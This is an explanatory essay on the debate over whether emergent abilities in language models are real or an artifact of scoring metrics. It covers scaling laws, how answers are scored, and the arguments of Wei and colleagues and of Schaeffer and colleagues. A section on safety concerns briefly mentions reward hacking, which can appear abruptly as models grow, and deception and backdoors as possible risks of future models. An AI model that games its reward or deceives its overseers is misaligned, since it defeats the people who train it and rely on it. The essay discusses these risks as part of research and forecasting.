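# The mirage dispute over emergent abilities in language models, and how it came to a close

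## How a language model's abilities are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Developers usually train the same design at several sizes and test each size on tasks such as arithmetic, translation or exam questions. Many scores rise steadily with size, but Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that they appeared only in larger models and could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps in performance came from the way researchers had scored the models. Both sides relied on test scores plotted against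 model size, so much of the dispute is about what those scores measure.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Common words stay whole and rarer ones break into pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one widely used scheme turns "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens, because "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den" and the full stop counts as a token. The set of all tokens is called the vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

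At each step the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "the cat sat on the" it might give "mat" 0.3 and "floor" 0.1, with the remaining 0.6 spread over thousands of other tokens. To produce an answer, software picks a token (in many tests the most probable one), appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer string is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the last token.

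Each token in the training text is the correct answer for the tokens before it, so training needs no hand-written answers. Error is measured by the cross-entropy loss, or loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

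Kaplan and colleagues found that this average falls in a very regular way. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network (they left out those that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions). With enough training data, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the loss by about 0.84. At 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of roughly 2.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten for the correct token. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws for the amount of training data and for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

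The formula cannot hold at every scale, because it would eventually take the loss to zero, and no model can predict human text perfectly. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a version that includes a minimum loss. Van Duijn and colleagues give this version as L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. The minimum, 1.69, represents the uncertainty in the text itself. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

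These regularities are called scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes them as empirical patterns that hold within a controlled family of training runs and can fail when the data mixture, tokenizer or model design changes. Within such a family, they are accurate enough for developers to estimate the loss of a large training run from a set of smaller ones.

A language model's loss is an average over all kinds of text. A developer who knows that the next model will have a loss of 2.2 instead of 2.3 still does not know whether it will be able to add four-digit numbers. To find out, someone has to give the model addition problems and mark its answers. A test of this kind is called a downstream task, and it requires choosing how to mark the answers, which measuring the loss does not.

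### One answer, several scores

The correct answer to 4127 + 3586 is 7713. A model that fails to carry into the hundreds would write 7613. For simplicity, this example treats each digit as one token, though real tokenizers often group digits.

Exact string match gives 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, so this answer scores 0. Token edit distance is the number of token substitutions, additions or deletions needed to turn the output into the target. This answer needs one substitution, so its distance is 1, while a perfect answer would have a distance of 0. If the model had written 9999, it would still have scored 0 on exact string match, but its edit distance would have been 4.

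A tester can also score the probabilities behind the written answer instead of the text itself. Suppose the model gave the four correct digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, each measured with the correct earlier digits in place, and gave the wrong digit 6 a probability of 0.5 in the second position. Its average loss on the target is 0.31. A weaker model that gave the correct second digit only 0.1, and the wrong one 0.8, would also write 7613. Both models would get the same exact string match and edit distance scores, but the weaker model's loss would be 0.65, about twice as high. Even a metric that gives partial credit can miss an improvement if it is based only on the final text.

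Models usually don't have to write anything to answer multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The testing software reads the probability that the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question, discards the probabilities of all other continuations, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The table shows invented numbers for a question whose correct answer is B.

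| Option | Probability before rescaling | Share among the four options | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| B (correct) | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.3600 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Multiple-choice accuracy, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo call multiple choice grade, is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. Option A leads, so the score is 0. The Brier score uses all four shares. For each option it takes the squared difference between the share and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others) and adds these up, which gives 0.615. Lower is better: a perfect answer scores 0, four equal shares score 0.75, and complete confidence in one wrong option scores 2. By this measure the model in the example, though marked wrong, did somewhat better than an even guess. (For questions with two possible outcomes, Schaeffer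 and colleagues use a simpler form in the 2023 paper, the squared error on one outcome alone, which is half the sum.)

If a little of A's share moves to B, so that A has 0.44 and B has 0.46, accuracy rises from 0 to 1 and the Brier score falls from 0.615 to 0.490.

Exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy are all-or-nothing metrics. Token edit distance and the Brier score are smooth metrics, which change gradually as the errors or probabilities in the output change. Which kind is better depends on whether one wants to know how useful the answers are or how the model is changing. For the sum above, the answers 7613 and 2713 both have an edit distance of 1, although the first is wrong by one hundred and the second by five thousand. Someone who needs the sum for an invoice can use neither answer, so exact string match is the better score for that purpose.

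### How to read a scaling plot

A model's score on a test is usually its average over many questions. In a scaling plot, each point is one trained model, with its score on the vertical axis and its scale on the horizontal axis. Wei and colleagues mostly used training compute as the measure of scale and gave further plots using the number of parameters. The two kinds of plot usually have similar shapes because developers have tended to increase compute and parameters together, but they can differ. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, has a quarter as many parameters as the earlier Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train, so the two models are close together on the compute axis and far apart on the parameter axis.

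The horizontal axis is almost always logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the scale by ten. A linear axis could not practically show both a model with a hundred million parameters and one with a hundred billion. On a logarithmic axis, a rise that looks sudden may cover a tenfold increase in compute, which costs about ten times as much.

Plots of a model's score against its size often have very few points. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the GPT-3 family in March 2023, OpenAI offered four sizes to the public: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last two differ by a factor of 26, which takes up just over half the width of the plot on a logarithmic axis. If the score is low at 6.7 billion and high at 175 billion, the plotted line between them isn't based on tests of any models in that range. The ability might have grown evenly across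 the gap or appeared all at once somewhere inside it.

The vertical axis needs a reference line at the score that guessing would earn. Chance is 25 percent with four options and 50 percent with two. For a four-digit sum scored by exact string match, it is close to zero, because random digits would be right once in ten thousand tries. So "near chance" is a different score on different tests. Models can also score below chance. van Duijn and colleagues describe a test in which the worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because every good bet happens to win and every bad bet to lose. The models then have to judge a bet whose outcome went against the odds. The smaller models score around chance, and the larger ones score below it.

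The length of the test also affects how close a score is to chance. On 100 questions, the smallest accuracy above zero is 1 percent. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score exactly zero on such a test about nine times out of ten, and will look the same on the plot as a model that cannot add at all. Scores on two-option questions are noisy, and a model that is only guessing will quite often score 55 on 100 of them. A flat line at the bottom of a plot may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the test was too short to detect a small one.

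### Sharpness and unpredictability

The 2022 definition contains two claims, which Schaeffer and colleagues listed separately in 2023. The first, sharpness, is that performance rises from near chance to high over a small range of scale. The second, unpredictability, is that nobody can forecast from smaller models the scale at which this rise will happen. Wei and colleagues inferred unpredictability from the ability's absence in small models. That inference is sound if a forecaster has only the flat part of the curve, but less secure if the forecaster also has some other measurement of the same small models.

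A curve can rise sharply and still be predictable. In a simple hypothetical case from Zhao, an underlying score rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale, and the benchmark reports only whether the score has passed a fixed threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, but anyone who can measure the underlying score in small models can extend the trend and calculate where the jump will be.

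Results can also be hard to predict when the metric has no built-in jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found in their 2024 study that switching to the Brier score, which has none, did not make multiple-choice results predictable from compute. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option B in the table above from 0.08 to 0.10, but also raises that of the wrong option A from 0.10 to 0.15. B's share among the options then falls from 0.40 to 0.37. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, which the scaling laws for loss do not predict.

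Evidence that a curve is smooth under some metric counts against the claim that an ability emerges sharply, but it doesn't settle whether the ability could have been predicted. Predictability probably matters more than sharpness to a developer deciding whether to pay for a training run, or to a government trying to prepare for its results.

### What it would mean for the dispute to close

A scientific controversy closes when the parties stop contesting the question, for whatever reason and whether or not anyone found the truth. Recent accounts tend to treat this one as partly settled. Zhao writes that metric choice or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, and that some jumps reflect real transitions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the suddenness as contested and do not take a side. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an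 ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a binary metric but climbs steadily under a finer one.

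## 2020 to 2022: sudden jumps are reported and named

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described GPT-3, a family of eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The paper tested all eight on ten kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. Each prompt contained some solved examples followed by a new problem, a method known as few-shot prompting. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

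The largest model solved 80.2 percent of three-digit additions and 94.2 percent of three-digit subtractions. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems about half the time and every other kind less than 10 percent of the time. Memorization probably doesn't explain the difference. The team searched the training data for the three-digit test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers also included mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which a model that was looking up sums would be unlikely to make.

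Even the largest model did worse on longer numbers, solving every two-digit addition but only about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones. A strict scoring rule does not always produce a jump, however. In the same paper, scores on a set of word puzzles mostly grew smoothly with model size, although the model also had to produce the exact word.

### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

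Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers can predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. They used GPT-3's arithmetic as evidence. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time, but the 13-billion-parameter model reached 8 percent and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. Loss followed the smooth scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had found.

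An ability can appear abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly, because any single task accounts for a tiny part of what a model can output. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. The comparison doesn't help predict which ability will appear next or at what model size, and they wrote that it was unclear when or why the jumps happen.

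Their other two examples are weaker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects where random guessing scores 25 percent, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30 percent at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60 percent at 280 billion. But the second-largest Gopher model had only 7.1 billion parameters, so there were no models in the fortyfold gap between the two. The last example was a set of Google models that write computer programs. The share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent as the number of parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion. The score therefore grew only about as fast as the model, although it had barely changed over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

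### Two measures from BIG-bench

Three examples could not show how common such jumps were. In June 2022, Srivastava and colleagues published BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, which made a broader count possible. They also proposed two measures of how a score changes with scale, called linearity and breakthroughness.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the definitions. Both measures start from the difference between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst. Linearity divides this difference by the root mean square of the steps between neighboring models. Breakthroughness divides it by the square root of the median squared step, which a single huge step hardly affects. If five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, both measures equal 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80,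 linearity falls to about 2.1 and breakthroughness rises to 80. (Schaeffer and colleagues reused breakthroughness in 2023 as an "emergence score".)

Both measures account for the order of the models by size but not for the gaps between them. A score that rises evenly with the logarithm of size will therefore look more like a breakthrough if the largest model is much bigger than the rest. Both measures also depend on the metric used for scoring, so they can't distinguish a jump in ability from one produced by the metric.

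An early comparison of tasks labelled linear and breakthrough suggested that the jumps were related to loss. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plotted performance on 12 linear tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks against perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Accuracy on the linear tasks rose gradually, but performance on the breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1). At the same point, the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters began to separate correct options from incorrect ones more clearly.

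### Where the word "emergent" came from

The idea behind the term goes back to *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), an essay about physics. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out how large systems behave. New properties appear at each level of complexity and need research of their own. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

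Some of Anderson's examples involve no sudden change. The ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it invert at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, the idea of inversion no longer makes sense. Along this series, molecules gradually come to have a fixed shape, which ammonia lacks. The essay also discusses phase transitions, but they are mathematically sharp only in the limit of very large systems.

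*Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) brought Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" into the discussion of machine learning. Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from having more of something, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes. Uranium is a sharp case because a nuclear reaction starts only when there is enough of it, packed densely enough, whereas labor specializes gradually as human populations grow.

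Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition from Steinhardt: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." Their narrower definition covered abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. They wrote that performance stays near chance until models reach a critical scale and then rises, and they called this change a phase transition. Steinhardt had treated phase transitions as a separate category, but sharpness was now part of the meaning of "emergent". Critics in 2023 attacked this claim of sharpness, which Anderson's argument did not require.

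### The cases that Wei and colleagues collected

Wei and colleagues, of Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina, mostly gathered results that other teams had already published. Nearly all the results came from five model families. The table gives the number of models they listed in each family and the gap between the two largest.

| Family | Developer | Models listed | Second-largest (billion parameters) | Largest (billion parameters) | Ratio |
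|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8 | 13 | 175 | 13 |
| LaMDA | Google | 13 | 69 | 137 | 2 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 4 | 7.1 | 280 | 39 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 4 | 7.1 | 70 | 10 |
| PaLM | Google | 3 | 62 | 540 | 9 |

The size at which an ability appeared varied between model families. On a BIG-bench arithmetic task, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. On 14 other BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance while much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models stayed close to it. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and design differences might explain this, and said that an ability has no fixed threshold.

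"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" offers as its best evidence for unpredictability a case in which researchers saw the results from smaller models and misjudged what was holding them back. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when its prompt contained one solved example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

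Wei and colleagues also counted techniques that help only large models as emergent abilities. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, improved LaMDA's scores on math word problems only at around 68 billion parameters. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped those with 68 billion. Other researchers soon found that this training gave a similar benefit to an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

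Two members of the team sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand to see how common emergence was. They labeled 67 as emergent. Performance on others improved smoothly, and on dozens no model beat chance. The share of emergent tasks was not especially high in arithmetic or mathematics, which surprised the team because some of the earliest examples of emergence had come from arithmetic.

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* adds 51 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from other papers and 12 prompting or training techniques to those 67 tasks. The total overstates the independent evidence because the 51 subjects are parts of one exam with one scoring rule. About half of the entries, 70, are tasks that emerged only in the largest Chinchilla or PaLM model. Each of those models is about ten times the size of the next smaller one, so these entries are poor evidence that the jumps were sharp.

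### Loss compared with error rate

Wei and colleagues posted their paper in June 2022 and revised it that October, six months before the mirage paper appeared. In the revised version, they already raised the objection about metrics, warning that exact string match can make steady improvement on long answers look sudden because small gains on each token compound. They cited BIG-bench on the need to consider metrics, so the point was older than their paper.

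"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also tested whether small models were improving in ways that the error rate missed. It compared loss with error rate on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped. Flat loss while the error rate stayed near chance would have meant that the small models were not improving. Instead, loss fell on all six tasks for models of up to 27 billion parameters, even though their error rates had hardly changed. This agreed with the findings in the BIG-bench paper.

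The details are less friendly to the idea of a smooth ability hidden behind a harsh score. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve itself bent at the size where the error rate began to fall. A jump due entirely to the metric would not need such a bend. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together across the smaller models and came apart only at a certain size, when accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues explained that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities, which lowers the loss on its own. Part of the early improvement was therefore a reduction in misplaced confidence, and the models may not have been getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. (One of these tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.)

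Wei and colleagues also tested whether the jumps persisted when answers could earn partial credit. They rescored three tasks (modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and a task about the periodic table) with all the metrics that BIG-bench provided. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or runs of words an answer shares with the correct one. Scores still jumped on all three tasks, and they concluded that exact string match did not fully explain the jumps.

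Of the three tasks, only transliteration is convincing evidence, because its answers are long enough for partial credit to matter. The paper left out word unscrambling because credit for matching words is meaningless when the answer is a single word. The same objection seems to apply to arithmetic, where a sum with one wrong digit counts as a wrong word. The paper's appendix lists the periodic-table task among those that improved smoothly.

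"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) pointed out that abilities also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer in which errors could compound. Compounding errors therefore can't explain those jumps, but the metric still could, because multiple-choice accuracy is all-or-nothing.

Wei and colleagues still called these abilities emergent because the falling loss did not explain the jumps or let them predict the model size at which the next one would occur. Schaeffer and colleagues later drew a much stronger conclusion from the same kind of observation.

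### Why safety researchers cared

Concern about sudden abilities predated the 2022 definition. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, replied to a long report on large general-purpose models. Steinhardt agreed with the report that emergence was a central theme, but thought it should have concluded from this that such systems could quickly become very different.

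The 2022 post turned this into an argument about forecasting. Most machine-learning researchers predict future systems by extending present trends, and Steinhardt used translation as an example of a jump that this method can miss. GPT-3's translation score rises from about 5 to 25 BLEU points between 100 million and 400 million parameters, although nobody designed the models to translate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a similar pattern for Romanian to English, with scores of 1.3 at 125 million parameters, 20.7 at 350 million and 39.5 at 175 billion. Half of the total gain came in the first and smallest step up in size. BLEU gives some credit for imperfect translations, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the jump. But BLEU also rewards runs of matching words, which very poor translations rarely contain.

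Steinhardt listed four such shifts in the history of AI, dated roughly 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that trends would break increasingly often. Four hand-picked cases are weak support for an accelerating pattern, and he acknowledged that selection and recency bias had probably affected his list. He advised preparing for failures that systems at the time did not show. One of his examples was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by doing something its designers did not want. Researchers had found that this sometimes begins abruptly as models grow.

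Ganguli and colleagues added an economic reason for concern. Developers can predict a larger model's loss, which makes it less risky to spend millions of dollars on training it, but they cannot use that prediction to foresee the model's harmful abilities. Tests on smaller models may miss those abilities, so developers may discover them only after release.

To illustrate this, they asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task the models were not built for and, in their view, should not be given. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.9.

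But this bias grew smoothly with model size, as did the toxicity of the models' output in another of their experiments. The danger in these cases was that nobody might think to test for the behavior. Smooth growth gives no warning if nobody measures it, so this part of the safety argument would hold even if the mirage claim were entirely correct. The part that depends on abrupt jumps was more vulnerable to that claim. Wei and colleagues named deception and hidden "backdoor" vulnerabilities among the risks that might exist only in future models, and added that risks that increase with scale deserve attention whether or not they meet the definition of emergent.

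## April 2023: the argument that the metric makes the jump

Rylan Schaeffer, then a second-year graduate student at Stanford, began to doubt the reported jumps while listening to a lecture about them. He recalled in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that many of the abilities seemed to appear only when researchers evaluated the models in certain specific ways. He, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo posted a paper about this on April 28, 2023. The BIG-bench team and Wei and colleagues had already warned that a strict metric can make steady improvement look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues added a formula for how this could happen and tested it in three ways.

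In their account, an apparent jump comes mainly from a metric that distorts the model's error rate per token. Short tests can then hide small models' low scores, and a shortage of large models leaves a gap in the curve where scores rise.

### From loss to accuracy

The derivation starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (c / N)^a

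Here c and a are positive constants for a given model family. The power law is only an illustration, and the argument applies to any loss that falls smoothly as models grow.

Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability p of the correct token is

p = e^(−loss)

Now suppose that the correct answer has L tokens and that the tester uses exact string match. If every token has the same chance p of being right, and an error on one token says nothing about the others, the chance of a perfect answer is

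accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

Token edit distance behaves differently. Each of the L tokens has a chance of 1 − p of being wrong, so the expected number of wrong tokens is

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

This is only approximate. Missing or surplus tokens add to the distance, while an answer that is right but shifted by one place has a smaller distance than its number of wrong positions. (The paper's appendix prints the formula as L(1 − ε), with ε as the error rate. That is a slip for Lε, and the main text has it right.)

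The table works through an answer of five tokens.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss | Accuracy (p⁵) | Edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rises by only 3 percentage points between the first two rows, where the model gets one more token right on average, but by 45 points between the last two, where it gains three quarters of a token. Edit distance falls in proportion to the error rate throughout. A researcher who saw only the accuracy column would think nothing happened until p passed 0.5.

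A short test makes the flat part of the curve look flatter because it can record a low success rate as zero. At p = 0.3, the model solves about one problem in 400, so it would score zero on a 100-problem test 78 percent of the time. A tester would need about 1,230 problems for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer. OpenAI's original arithmetic tests had 2,000 problems of each kind, so test length probably matters less for them than for BIG-bench tasks, some of which have only a few dozen questions.

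The formula covers only written answers. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on each question's score flipping from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the most probable. But a plotted score is an average over many questions. If different questions flip at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. It rises sharply only if many questions flip at about the same size, and the metric doesn't explain why they would.

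### Longer answers move the curve without making it steeper

In the formula, multiplying the loss by L has the same effect on accuracy as multiplying the constant c by L^(1/a). On a logarithmic axis, the curve for five-token answers is therefore the curve for one-token answers shifted to the right. If a = 1, a model needs five times as many parameters to be as accurate on five-token answers as a smaller model is on one-token answers.

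Longer answers still look more emergent on a real plot because the plot covers a limited range of model sizes. The smallest model tested may already be well up the one-token curve, so the plot shows only the upper part of that curve. The five-token curve starts to climb at larger sizes, so the plot also shows the flat stretch before the climb.

How steeply accuracy rises depends on a, the speed at which the loss falls as models grow. Accuracy goes from 10 to 90 percent as the loss shrinks by a factor of about 22. With a = 1, this takes a model 22 times as large, which is less than the size difference between the two largest GPT-3 models Schaeffer and colleagues tested. With a = 0.076, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured on web text, it would take a model more than 10¹⁷ times as large, so the rise would be too gradual to call a jump.

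The derivation produces a sharp rise only if the loss on the answer's tokens falls much faster than the loss on text in general. This is plausible for arithmetic, because the question fully determines the answer and the loss can approach zero, whereas the next word of a web page always remains partly uncertain. But the scaling laws for general text don't establish it, so researchers have to measure it for each task. On the three LaMDA tasks with written answers that Wei and colleagues checked, the loss curve also bent, so some of the sharpness was already in the loss.

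### The assumption of independent errors

Schaeffer and colleagues said in a footnote that the independence assumption is untrue, but defended using it because the results resemble the published jumps. In the appendix, they added that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false" and that modeling the dependencies between errors was beyond their scope.

Part of the formula survives without the assumption. The model in the earlier example, which gave the digits of 7713 probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, will write the whole number with a probability equal to their product, 0.29. Its average loss was 0.31, and e^(−4 × 0.31) is also 0.29. For a single problem, then, the loss on the correct answer gives the chance of a perfect answer exactly, however the digits depend on one another. (This holds if the software samples tokens according to their probabilities. If it always takes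 the most probable token, the answer to a given problem is either always right or always wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues tested both settings.)

Raising the average p over many problems to the power L can give the wrong accuracy. Suppose L is 5 and a model has a 0.99 chance of getting each token right on half of the problems and a 0.01 chance on the other half. Its average p is 0.5, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.03, but the true accuracy is 0.48. In this extreme case accuracy is close to the average p, and switching to edit distance would hardly change the shape of the curve. The more a model's errors are concentrated on the same problems, the less of the jump the metric can explain.

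The formula for edit distance is more open to error because once a model has written a wrong digit, it chooses the later ones with that mistake in front of it. The loss is measured with correct earlier digits, so it no longer describes what the model does. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models become more likely to make mistakes after they have already made some, and that this is also true of larger models. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

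Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the power of L directly on five later models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three kinds of task each repeat one operation many times: shifting each letter of a string along the alphabet, adding long integers, and multiplying strings of quantum operators. They used up to 100 problems for most lengths and allowed no calculators or code. If the error rate per step were constant, accuracy would decay exponentially with length. Accuracy fell faster than that on all 19 curves, each of which covers one model on one version of a task. It stayed nearly perfect on short strings and collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps across the curves.

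This is evidence against the formula, but only weak evidence against the idea behind it. Exact string match is even harsher than p^L on long answers, though the two are close on short ones. In one of the laws that Hou and colleagues fitted, the error rate per step grows by 0.3 to 10 percent with each added step, so it is 1 to 46 percent higher for five steps than for one. These models are very different from GPT-3, so the figures give only a rough sense of the likely error in the 2023 derivation.

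Errors also depend on a digit's position. *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes a class of addition problems on which a model always got the first three digits right, because they formed a single token, and made its mistakes at the fourth. The number of carries had no clear effect. A four-digit answer may therefore be two tokens with very different chances of error, rather than four tokens, so the number of digits is a poor stand-in for L.

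### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues drew three predictions from the formula. Switching to a smooth metric should make the jump disappear. On a test with more questions, small models should score above zero even on exact string match. As answers get longer, accuracy should fall by a constant factor per token, while edit distance should grow roughly linearly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on the four GPT-3 sizes then publicly available, by having them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples. Scored by exact string match, the models showed the familiar jump for targets four or five digits long. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test problems, every model scored above chance on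 both tasks. The effect of length was also roughly as predicted on both metrics.

The best feature of this design is that both plots score the same outputs from the same models, so any change in the curve's shape must come from the scoring.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci raised several objections in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, revised in August 2026. They question how much the derivation explains, but don't dispute its algebra. One objection is that edit distance is a strange way to measure arithmetic, because it ignores how far the answer is from the correct number.

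The mirage claim requires edit distance only to show that outputs are getting closer to the target, not to be a useful measure of arithmetic. But outputs can get closer for reasons that have little to do with adding. A model that writes four random digits gets about 3.6 of them wrong on average. If it learns to estimate the first digit from the sizes of the two numbers, that falls to about 2.7, although it still cannot carry. A smooth curve may reflect the growth of such partial skills, while the skill needed to complete the answer develops later and faster.

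Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar problem on BIG-bench's word-unscrambling task. Edit distance improved steadily with training compute at first, then levelled off. It was only weakly related to exact string match, and for all but the smallest models it hardly distinguished easy words from hard ones. Even a perfect forecast of edit distance would therefore not be enough to predict how many words the next model would unscramble.

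A second objection in the survey concerns the plots for the longer tests, which have a logarithmic vertical axis. A rise from 0.1 to 1 percent takes up as much height on that axis as a rise from 10 to 100 percent. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on the longer answers goes from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent at the largest model, and ask why that is not a jump.

A logarithmic axis is a natural choice for checking the formula, in which the logarithm of accuracy equals −L times the loss. The plot also supports the second prediction by showing that the small models' accuracy was above zero. It can't show that the rise on an ordinary axis is gradual, and the paper's own formula implies that it isn't. Schaeffer and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that emergent abilities "evaporate" with better statistics. Better statistics remove the impression that small models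 cannot do the task at all, but they don't change the steep part of the accuracy curve.

The survey also objects that the match between formula and data is only qualitative, with no error bounds or statistical tests, and that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular. Both objections seem fair. With only four models, and a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two, even a perfectly regular curve would be weak evidence of smoothness.

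Any curve that rises steadily becomes a straight line under a suitable change of vertical scale, so one can object that finding a smooth metric after the jump is known proves little. The objection is weaker because Schaeffer and colleagues didn't invent metrics to fit each case. The Brier score dates from 1950 and was already in BIG-bench, and giving partial credit for a nearly correct answer is common practice. However, none of their tests fitted a curve to small models and then checked its forecast against a larger one, although the paper uses "predictable" alongside "smooth" throughout.

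Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." Successful forecasts would justify that claim, but the GPT-3 experiment included none. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

### Which metrics show jumps on BIG-bench

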